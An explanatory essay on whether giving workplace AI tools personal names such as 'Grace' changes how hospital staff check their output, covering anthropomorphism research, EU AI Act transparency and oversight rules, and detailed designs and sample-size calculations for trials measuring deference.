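First names in particular can cause confusion, because a large hospital probably already employs a Grace. A note that reads "Grace did the summary" could then refer to a nurse or a program, and a doctor who thinks a nurse wrote the summary may check it differently. A surname or an unusual spelling wouldn't help much in conversation.

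A functional name won't necessarily stop staff from treating a chatbot like a person. For *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), Gulay, Picco and colleagues ran three workshops in which 22 qualitative researchers used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Perplexity to summarise interviews. Participants often described their relationship with the AI in ways that didn't match how they behaved in the chat. Staff may sincerely call a program a tool and still talk to it as they would to a colleague, so their own account of whether a name affects them is weak evidence.

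A job title adds the least. It can tell staff where the tool fits into their work, but a sentence such as "the program writes a draft and the ward doctor approves it" does that more precisely and also identifies who has to check the draft.

### Women's names for office assistants

Elsa, Lilli and Eliza are women's names, and Humphrey and Art are men's. Five names are too few to show a general preference, but giving a woman's name to a program that does clerical work for doctors or executives repeats an old stereotype of women as assistants. This objection is about values and doesn't depend on whether the name changes how staff check the tool's output.

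Whether a name's gender changes deference is an open question. The gender stereotyping that Nass and Moon described involved desktop computers and may not carry over to chatbots, and none of the robo-adviser studies compared a man's name with a woman's.

A neutral name such as Alex avoids choosing a gender, though staff may still settle on "he" or "she". An organisation that wants a first name could also alternate between men's and women's names across its tools, but it would then have to decide which tool gets which name and justify, for example, calling the tool that analyses the budget George and the one that types letters Grace.

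### The case for a first name

If staff accept too many wrong answers, a first name could help by making the software seem fallible. In the robo-adviser experiments, people seemed less willing to follow or keep an adviser called Charles. But a name increased people's trust in Alex, and nobody in these studies was looking for errors in a document.

A first name may also make a tool's faults easier to discuss. At a shift handover, staff can easily say "Grace keeps leaving out allergies", and everyone knows which program they mean. An organisation with a Document Assistant, a Document Helper and a Drafting Assistant may receive vaguer complaints. However, "the Drafter keeps leaving out allergies" would work about as well, and no study seems to have compared how often staff report errors in tools with and without first names.

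Attributing more blame to AI may also reduce automation bias, according to *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues, 2026). Someone who thinks of omissions as Grace's habit, for example, might look out for them. The subgroup result for ALEX-3 is weak evidence against this.

The most practical argument for a friendly name is that it could persuade more staff to use a good tool. Suppose doctors at a hospital write 1,000 discharge summaries a week, with or without the tool. Of the summaries they write alone, 3% contain a serious error. Of the tool's drafts, 5% do, and doctors miss 40% of those errors, so 2% of the summaries finished with the tool are wrong. Now suppose that naming the tool "Grace" raises its use from 600 summaries a week to 700, but also raises the share of missed errors to 42%, so that 2.1% of the summaries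 finished with it are wrong. The total number of summaries with a serious error would still fall slightly, from 24 a week to an average of 23.7.

Discharge Summary Drafter: 600 × 0.02 + 400 × 0.03 = 24 errors a week

Grace: 700 × 0.021 + 300 × 0.03 = 23.7 errors a week

The extra use almost exactly makes up for the weaker checking. If doctors working alone made errors in only 2% of summaries, the functional name would do slightly better, with 20 errors against 20.7. It would also do better if the hospital required everyone to use the program, with 20 errors against 21, because the personal name could not increase use.

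These figures are invented, and the assumption about use favours Grace more than the evidence supports. High usage of Lilli at McKinsey doesn't show that its name helped, because the firm had no unnamed version for comparison. A persona may even discourage use, as it seemed to in the share-trading experiment by Back and colleagues. Encouraging use also becomes a weaker reason for choosing a name as AI becomes a routine part of office work and staff need less persuading.

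### How technology workers weigh human-like design

People who build and write about software see arguments on both sides. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 30 American technology workers, including engineers, designers, product managers, writers and policy analysts. The paper dates from December 2025, but the groups met in October and November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

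One product manager said that naming a project helps to "humanize the relationship" and gives the project a personality. The comment was about work projects in general, but managers have the same motive for naming AI agents. Others valued being able to talk to software in ordinary language and refine an answer in small steps.

Their main worry about trust was that fluent, human-like answers hide mistakes. A content manager said such answers make a tool intuitive, but readers think they sound good and move on, so errors are harder to detect. An engineer described a command from an AI that would have been dangerous to run, and considered accuracy far more important than human-likeness. A designer's superiors wanted human-like features even though the company's own research had found users reluctant.

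Participants noticed different dangers depending on their jobs. Policy workers made 27 of the 35 comments about fraud and abuse, while communications staff and writers talked most about factual errors. A communications team that chooses a tool's name on its own may consider how the name sounds in an announcement but overlook how it reads in a patient's file. The people who will check the tool's work should therefore help choose it.

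Díaz and colleagues treat anthropomorphism as a hazard, meaning a condition that can lead to harm but doesn't have to. They want developers to find out which features create which hazards, and don't conclude that designers should remove everything human-like. A hospital that followed this advice would decide separately on the name, the portrait and the chatty style. The focus groups recorded professionals' opinions about human-like AI in general, so they can't show how a first name affects staff's checking of the tool's output.

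### What EU law requires

Two articles of the EU's AI Act bear on a tool's identity. One requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the other requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI. Neither forbids giving a tool a first name.

The oversight rule on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, stay aware that they may tend to over-rely on it ("automation bias"), and override it. The provider is usually the company that developed the system, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it.

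This rule doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as many medical devices. Systems in use before those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation also softened employers' training duty from ensuring that staff understand AI well enough to taking measures to support their understanding.

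The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* questions whether the Act should target awareness of automation bias. It argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, if a hospital buys a plainly labelled program and introduces it to staff as Grace, the hospital has changed the context in which doctors use it, but the supplier has the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias.

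The disclosure rule has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

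An organisation can be a provider without selling anything. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a public authority that develops a chatbot in-house and runs it for its own use under its own name or trademark. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they show how the Commission expects regulators to apply it.

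Most staff tools will probably fall under the exception for obvious cases. The Commission's examples include an internal assistant for properly trained staff who know that they are using AI. But it reads the exception narrowly, and lists a human profile picture and a natural-sounding voice among the features that can make it less obvious that a tool is an AI. It also warns that the word "assistant" or a misleading human-like representation isn't enough to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. "Discharge Summary Drafter", like "Grace", doesn't tell them either, since a drafter could be a person.

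The rules are stricter for AI agents that contact people on the organisation's behalf. According to the European Commission, such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. A finance department could call its agent Grace, but an email from Grace to a supplier would have to make clear that an AI wrote it for the company.

The Commission says that disclosure should help people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. It can do this for someone who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person, but it does much less for staff who already know they are using an AI. For example, the doctors who followed a worthless classification of patients knew that it came from an AI.

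### What an AI developer allows

Companies that build a tool on another firm's model also have to follow that firm's rules. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lets a business give Claude a different name and personality and keep the underlying model confidential. But Claude should not deny being Claude, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

These rules protect staff from being lied to but don't guarantee that they can find out which model they are using. If a hospital ran Grace on Claude and kept the model confidential, Grace might decline to tell a doctor which model it ran on. The hospital has to publish the model and version itself if it wants doctors to know.

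The developer also shapes part of a tool's persona before the organisation names it. Díaz and colleagues mention that some developers have deliberately chosen not to have their chatbots apologise, citing Claude as an example. An organisation should therefore look at how the finished tool writes, because a chatty model will still sound chatty under a plain name.

### Grace or Discharge Summary Drafter?

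Suppose a hospital is choosing between these two names for a program that reads a patient's record and writes a draft for the ward doctor to correct and sign. The worst likely mistake is leaving something out, such as an allergy, which the doctor could easily miss because nothing on the page looks wrong.

"Discharge Summary Drafter" is the better choice. Doctors have to produce a summary for every patient, so the program doesn't need a charming name to get their attention. The functional name can't be confused with a colleague's, doesn't suggest a gender and reminds doctors that the text is a draft. Its main drawback is its length, and staff will soon shorten it to "the Drafter". The hospital should put "AI" in front of it on the screen, because the name alone doesn't show that the program is AI.

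This judgement rests on small advantages. If doctors had been ignoring a program that performed better than they did unaided, and a trial showed that they used it more when it was called Grace, the hospital would have a good reason to choose that name. It could then limit the persona by leaving out the portrait, calling the program "it" and keeping the style plain. The experiment with David suggests that the style matters more than the name here.

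Whichever name it chooses, the hospital should follow the untested advice of Wiles and colleagues and appoint a human owner for the program, such as a senior doctor with the authority to suspend it. The owner would be responsible for the program's overall performance, and the doctor who signs a summary would be responsible for that summary. The hospital needs to put this in writing, because a busy doctor who sees the owner's name on the screen could otherwise blame the owner for mistakes in a summary the doctor signed. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues similarly call for a clearer division of liability between health professionals, the organisations that introduce AI and its developers.

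The screen should also show the model, its version and the date of the last change, and the hospital should store these details with each summary. If allergies start to disappear from summaries in March, the owner can check whether the software changed that month. An engineer in the focus groups pointed out that guidelines for version one of a model may no longer apply to version two, so after each update the owner should test the program again on old cases and tell doctors what has changed. Otherwise, a doctor who learned last year that the program never misses an allergy may keep relying on that experience.

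Review standards should state what the doctor has to compare with the original record. For a discharge summary, that would include allergies, drug doses, pending test results and follow-up appointments. An instruction to "review carefully" is too vague, and rereading the draft won't reveal what it leaves out. The program could show the allergy list from the record beside the draft, so that checking takes seconds.

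The hospital should be careful about which decisions it asks doctors to document. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues warn that professionals may rely on an AI too much if they have to document each time they override it. Accepting the draft would take one click, while correcting it would take an explanation. It would be fairer to require the same short note either way, for example that the doctor has compared the allergies with the patient's record.

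They also recommend that, depending on the context, hospitals warn users against treating AI tools as human, and that people speak of an AI's reliability instead of trust in it. The announcement to staff could leave out phrases such as "your trusted new colleague" and give a measured figure that doctors can use, such as how many of the last 1,000 drafts left out an allergy. They present their recommendations as a way to stimulate thinking about policy, and no experiment supports the advice on wording.

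A hospital that already uses the name Grace has less reason to change it. Staff would have to learn a new name, old notes would refer to a tool that no longer seemed to exist, and the benefit is uncertain. The hospital could keep the name and put the owner, the version display and the review standards in place first.

The hospital should reconsider its choice if Grace is ever to talk to patients. A doctor reviews and sends the summaries, but a chatbot that answers questions about them would deal with patients directly. In the EU, the hospital could then no longer rely on the exception for obvious cases, because the public includes children, older people and others who may not realise that Grace is software. The European Commission also expects that chatbots giving health advice will probably need to remind people from time to time that they are talking to an AI.

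## How can an organisation test whether a name changes deference?

A hospital choosing between "Grace" and "Discharge Summary Drafter" could plant errors in draft summaries, show the same drafts to two groups of doctors under different names, and count how many errors each group catches. A name's effect is probably small, so a reliable answer takes hundreds of doctors, though smaller organisations have some ways to manage with fewer.

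### Four introductions to one program

The trial should vary the name and the role label separately. The hospital randomly gives each doctor one of four introductions, which differ only in the program's name and in whether they call it "an AI tool" or "an AI employee". Suppose the doctors then catch these shares of the planted errors:

| | "An AI tool" | "An AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge Summary Drafter | 50% | 47% |
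| Grace | 48% | 41% |

The personal name lowers the share by 2 points when the program is called a tool and by 6 when it is called an employee, an average of 4. The employee label lowers it by 3 points under the functional name and by 7 under "Grace", an average of 5. Together, the name and the label lower the share by 9 points, more than the 5 points their separate effects add up to. A trial that compared only the nameless tool with the named employee, as the ALEX-3 experiment did, would show the 9-point fall but not how much of it was due to the name, the label or their combination.

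Everything else in the four introductions should match, including how long they say the program has been in use. They should all call it "it" and show no portrait. The hospital could also use several first names and several functional names, so that the result doesn't depend on what doctors think of the name "Grace".

The drafts must be the same for everyone, so the hospital should generate them once and save them. A live model might write differently when its instructions include the name Grace. Rønning (2026), in *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, registered a trial that also uses AI messages written in advance instead of a live model.

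Asking a model to plant the errors may not work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which describes a test of how well people work with AI, reports that a model refused in all five attempts to state a falsehood about the test materials, and sometimes explained why, which revealed the deception. The test now uses code to insert errors after the model has replied. It copies two kinds of error common in AI summaries: statements the source doesn't support, and omissions.

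A doctor must also be able to find each error by checking the patient's record. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that people can't tell a system's good advice from its bad if its errors follow no pattern they can detect. The best policy is then to follow the system always or never, depending on whether it is more accurate than the person.

Suppose each doctor reviews five summaries, each with ten sections covering topics such as allergies, doses and follow-up appointments. Ten of the 50 sections contain an error. Scoring by section means an omission counts the same as a false statement. Some of the correct sections should contain surprising facts, such as an unusually high dose that a specialist ordered. Otherwise, a doctor who objects to anything odd would score well without checking the record.

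The organisation should run the trial with the doctors who will use the program, before its launch, while they have no habits or opinions about it. Wiles and colleagues' method of allocation is a good model. They balanced their groups by field, by how often managers reviewed other people's work and by daily AI use, and they rotated the documents so that each appeared equally often in each position. They also gave managers a short error-finding task beforehand, which let the researchers adjust for differences in skill.

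The hospital should stop participants from using another AI to do the checking, or at least record when they do. In the trials for *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a model given a faulty draft and its source corrected every error in all 15 runs.

After a doctor submits the summaries, the hospital can ask a few questions about their contents without letting the doctor see the drafts. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends marking an answer right if it correctly describes the submitted work, even if the work is wrong. A doctor who can't say what dose a summary recommends may well have signed it unread. The answers help to distinguish doctors who checked and missed an error from those who deferred.

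The hospital should wait until the end to ask doctors what the program was called and how the introduction described it, because asking earlier would draw attention to the name. It should keep doctors who answer wrongly in the main analysis. Wiles and colleagues did this with managers who misremembered who had written the documents, and treated the answers as a separate result.

Doctors who don't notice the name will dilute its measured effect. In the ALEX-3 experiment, 76% of managers in the tool group correctly reported the author. If the same share of doctors notice the name and the rest are unaffected, a 5-point effect on those who notice will average 3.8 points across all doctors. Detecting the smaller difference takes about 73% more people.

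### Measuring how doctors treat advice

The hospital can count missed errors to find out whether doctors miss more of them when the program has a name. To find out why, it also needs to know what the doctors would have answered without the program. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people for an answer, show them the AI's answer, and then let them change their own.

Asking doctors for their own answer before they see the draft makes the task less like ordinary work, where the draft comes first, and may make them think harder. It therefore belongs in a second part of the trial, after the summaries.

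Where the advice is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a doctor would see a patient again in 4 weeks, the program suggests 10 and the doctor settles on 7, the weight is (7 − 4) ÷ (10 − 4) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it fully. The hospital should average the weights for good and bad advice separately, because a high weight is desirable only when the advice is good. If the doctor's first answer already matches the advice, the formula divides by zero and the case can't be used to measure deference.

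For yes-or-no questions, Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures. Both leave out cases in which the AI merely confirms the person's first answer.

relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer ÷ times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

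In their experiment, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine, using AI advice that the researchers had selected to be right exactly half the time. Highlighting the words behind the AI's judgement raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance changed little, from 71.9% to 69.5%. People became more willing to accept correction without becoming noticeably easier to mislead, which a single measure of agreement could not have shown.

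Signal detection theory, which treats checking as a search for errors, is another way to separate good judgement from a general willingness to accept answers. The hit rate (H) is the share of wrong answers that a doctor rejects, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of right answers the doctor rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

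sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity is how well the doctor tells wrong answers from right ones, and a score of zero means the doctor does no better than guessing. The criterion is how much evidence the doctor needs before rejecting an answer. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the same formulas to language models, calls a positive criterion conservative. That word is misleading here, because a doctor with a high positive criterion is reluctant to reject answers and so accepts more wrong ones.

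A doctor who catches all ten errors has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, which gives a hit rate of 10.5 ÷ 11, or about 0.95. The same correction applies to the false-alarm rate.

### Equal agreement, different judgement

In a hypothetical test, doctors answer 100 yes-or-no questions about patients, and the program is right on 80. On their own, the doctors get 60 of those 80 right, along with 16 of the 20 that the program gets wrong, so they initially disagree with the program on 36 questions. Nobody changes an answer that matches the program's. The table shows average results under the functional name and two possible results under "Grace".

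| Measure | Drafter | Grace, poorer judgement | Grace, readier acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 66 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| Agreement with the program | 80% | 80% | 87% |
| Switched after disagreeing | 44% | 44% | 64% |
| Acceptance of wrong output | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Rejection of right output | 10% | 17.5% | 5% |
| Relative AI reliance | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% | 6 ÷ 20 = 30% | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% |
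| Relative self-reliance | 12 ÷ 16 = 75% | 6 ÷ 16 = 38% | 9 ÷ 16 = 56% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 0.41 | 1.52 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Correct at the end | 84 | 72 | 85 |

The Drafter group and the Grace group with poorer judgement agree with the program equally often. They also have the same switch fraction, which is what *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the rate of switching after disagreeing. With the program's help, the Drafter group improves from 76 correct answers to 84, but the Grace group falls to 72. The Grace group switches at the wrong times, and its sensitivity is close to zero.

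The doctors in the last column can tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the Drafter group can, but they need more evidence before they reject an answer. They let three more errors through, but they also make fewer needless changes and finish with one more correct answer. Whether the hospital should worry about this depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best criterion. It multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the relative cost of the two mistakes. Here the odds are 80 to 20, or 4. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the result is:

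4 × 1/10 = 0.4

Taking the natural logarithm and dividing by the Drafter group's sensitivity gives the ideal criterion:

ln(0.4) ÷ 1.53 ≈ −0.60

All three groups are far more accepting than that. A doctor with the ideal criterion would catch about 18 of the 20 errors but would also reject about 35 of the 80 right answers. In practice, the doctor would check doubtful answers against the record, which the formula doesn't include.

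Anyone comparing trials should check how each one defines its measures. Raees and Papangelis calculate overreliance by dividing the number of right first answers changed to wrong ones by the number of initial disagreements. For the Drafter group, that is 4 out of 36, or 11%, although the same doctors accepted 40% of the wrong output.

### How many doctors does the trial need?

Suppose the hospital wants to detect a fall in errors caught from 50% to 45%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one (80% power). If every judgement were independent, each arm of the trial would need this many:

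(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.50 − 0.45)² ≈ 1,560

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much individual results vary by chance, and this variation is greatest when about half the errors are caught. The last bracket is the difference the hospital wants to detect. Because it is squared, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed.

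Each doctor judges ten errors, but this doesn't mean that 156 doctors are enough. A careful doctor will catch most of the ten and a hurried one few, so each extra judgement by the same person adds less information than a judgement by someone new. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* defines it as the variance between groups divided by the total variance, and here each doctor's ten judgements form a group. With a correlation of 0.2, the sample must grow by a factor called the design effect:

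1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

1,560 × 2.8 ÷ 10 ≈ 437 doctors per arm

Planting more errors helps only a little:

| Errors per doctor | Design effect | Doctors per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 562 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 437 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 375 |
| 40 | 8.8 | 344 |

Even with unlimited errors, the trial would need 312 doctors per arm, and most doctors would lose patience well before the fortieth error.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, but that range is for students in the same class, not repeated judgements by one person. With ten errors per doctor, a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the requirement to 297 doctors per arm, and 0.3 would raise it to 578. A pilot with a few dozen doctors would give the hospital its own rough estimate of the correlation.

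The ALEX-3 experiment, which had about 240 scored managers per group, provides a check on the calculation. Bedard left the smallest detectable effect blank in the public registration, but the published margin of error implies 80% power to detect a change of about 5.6 points in the share of errors caught. On that basis, detecting a 5-point change would take about 300 managers per group. That is somewhat fewer than the calculated 437, perhaps because the managers' scores varied less than the calculation assumes.

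The hospital can also test the role label without adding doctors. If it spreads 874 doctors over the four introductions, 437 see a personal name and 437 a functional one, and half of the 874 see "tool" and half "employee". But it would need about 3,500 doctors to detect a 5-point difference between the name's effect for a "tool" and its effect for an "employee". A hospital that would never call software an employee should leave that label out and use all its doctors to compare the names.

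The effect may also be smaller than 5 points. Detecting a fall from 60% to 58%, the same size as the change in the earlier example of 10,000 answers a day, would require about 2,650 doctors per arm.

### When there are only sixty doctors

A smaller hospital can show each doctor both names. Half the doctors review one set of drafts from "Grace" and then another from "Discharge Summary Drafter", and the rest see the names in the opposite order. The hospital also swaps the sets so that each appears equally often under each name. It then compares each doctor's reviews under the two names, so differences in skill between doctors largely cancel out.

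With ten errors under each name and the same correlation of 0.2, about 125 doctors in total would be enough to detect a 5-point difference:

1,560 × (1 − 0.2) ÷ 10 ≈ 125

A hospital with 60 doctors could detect a difference of about 7 points this way. If it split them into two groups of 30 with ten errors each, it could reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more.

The calculation assumes that the name affects everyone about equally. Doctors who see both names may also guess the purpose of the trial, or stay suspicious of "Grace" after finding an error in the Drafter's work. Leaving a week or two between the sets would help, as would presenting the names as two products under review. The hospital should tell participants the truth afterwards.

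Alternatively, eight hospitals with 110 doctors each could pool their results. They would all use the same drafts. Each would randomly assign its doctors to the two names, so that a hospital with unusually careful doctors contributes equally to both groups. Assigning each hospital a single name would be a mistake, because eight hospitals are too few for their differences to even out.

Assigning whole wards increases the number of doctors needed. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives an example with 20 people per group and a correlation of 0.05 between people in the same group, which produces a design effect of 1.95. If wards resembled those groups, the trial would need about 850 doctors per arm instead of 437, or 43 wards per arm. Adding wards generally increases statistical power more than adding doctors to the same wards.

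If the trial finds no significant difference, the hospital can't conclude that the name is harmless. It should decide beforehand what size of effect would matter, such as a fall of 5 points in errors caught, and call the name acceptable only if the margin of error excludes a fall that large. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) set a threshold in advance for some of their comparisons in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, using a pilot and their own view of what would matter in practice.

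### Testing the name in daily work

A trial with saved drafts shows what doctors do for an hour when they know someone is studying them. To see what they do on a busy ward, the hospital could rename the program in stages, which researchers call a stepped-wedge trial. All 12 wards might start with "Discharge Summary Drafter", and every two months three more wards, chosen at random, would switch to "Grace". Between the first and last switches, the hospital can compare wards that have switched with wards that haven't, which allows for winter pressure, new staff and anything else that affects every ward.

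Twelve wards would reveal only a large effect. Doctors who move between wards will also meet both names, which will make the difference look smaller. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that statisticians have worked out design effects for staged trials, trials in which groups try both versions, and trials that use earlier measurements, so the hospital can calculate how many wards it needs.

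Organisations sometimes run experiments on their own staff. Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026), in *Creating AI Coworkers*, registered a study of a large consulting firm whose employees can train AI agents on their own knowledge. Half of the employees, chosen at random, receive recognition and promotion opportunities for the agents they create. The experiment tests incentives, but a firm that can randomise these could also randomly assign whether an employee's AI tool has a personal name.

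The program's logs can record how often doctors accept a draft unchanged, what they edit, how long they keep it open and whether they look at the patient's record. Logs cover everyone at little cost and don't interrupt the work. But they don't show which drafts were wrong. If more doctors accept Grace's drafts unchanged, they may be checking less, or they may have stopped rewriting sentences that were already fine.

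To find out, the hospital needs experts to compare a random sample of drafts and final letters with the records, without knowing which name the doctor saw. Because errors are rare, the sample must be large. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error, the hospital would have to audit 31,200 drafts per name to find 1,560 errors, and more to account for similar judgements by the same doctor. A realistic audit of 1,000 drafts would find about 50 errors, which could reveal a very large drop in checking but not a change of a few percentage points.

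The hospital could plant errors in fictional patients' letters on its training system and ask doctors to review a few every month as part of their normal training. Planting errors in real patients' letters would reveal more, but it would be unsafe. If the hospital used the scores to judge individual doctors, they would check the fictional letters more carefully than the real ones.

The hospital should repeat its measurements after one, three and six months, because a name may matter most while it is new. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies measure reliance in single interactions rather than over time. When the last three wards switch to "Grace" in the staged renaming, the others will already have used the name for months, so the hospital should keep collecting data after that final switch. Leaving a few wards on the old name throughout would be even better, because the hospital would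 still have a comparison group.

### How such tests mislead

A trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for any of these measures. In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw the highlighted words accepted more correct advice, but both groups gave almost the same trust ratings (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7). Anthis and colleagues showed 577 Americans an AI that drew diagrams, then let them bid real money to use it on further tasks. People who had seen it fail on easy diagrams lowered their stated expectations of AI more than those who had seen it fail on hard ones, but their bids were not significantly lower.

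The errors in a trial can also change the behaviour it measures. In that experiment, bids averaged $0.27 among people who had seen one error in ten diagrams and $0.21 among those who had seen five. Doctors who notice that a fifth of the sections are wrong may become suspicious of the program whatever it is called, and the trial would then underestimate how much they defer to a program that is wrong 2% of the time. A trial with fewer errors would be more realistic but would need more drafts. The hospital shouldn't use the share of errors caught in the trial to predict the share that doctors will catch on the wards.

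The relative measures count only cases in which the doctor's first answer differed from the program's, which is a weakness because the name could affect those first answers. If doctors who expect help from "Grace" put less effort into their first attempt, the two groups will be compared on different sets of questions. Rønning's main test avoids this by including all eligible participants, whatever they answered first. The hospital could do the same, or reveal the program's name only after the first answer.

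A hospital that tests many subgroups, such as surgeons, night staff and recent graduates, is likely to find a statistically significant result by chance. It should therefore publish a short list of planned subgroups before it collects any data. Anthis and colleagues found a possible effect among people who rarely follow news and other content about AI, but they labelled it exploratory, so another study would need to confirm it.

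The most tempting mistake is to introduce the name at the same time as a better model. Suppose doctors use an AI tool that makes 100 errors a month, 60 of them easy to spot and 40 hard. They catch 80% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones. A new version, called "Grace", makes only 10 easy errors but still makes 40 hard ones, and doctors check its work as they did before. The share of all errors they catch falls from 56% to 32%, which could be mistaken for an effect of the name.

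| | Old version, "Drafter" | New version, "Grace" |
|---|---|---|
| Easy errors caught | 48 of 60 | 8 of 10 |
| Hard errors caught | 8 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Share of all errors caught | 56% | 32% |
| Errors that get through | 44 | 34 |

If a hospital gives its AI program a friendly name when it upgrades the model, the share of errors doctors catch could fall by 24 points even though their checking hasn't changed and fewer errors reach patients. A manager might wrongly conclude that the name had made doctors careless. The hospital should upgrade every ward on the same day and rename the program at a different time. It can also give doctors the same saved drafts before and after the upgrade, because the new model's writing can't affect how many errors they catch in those drafts.
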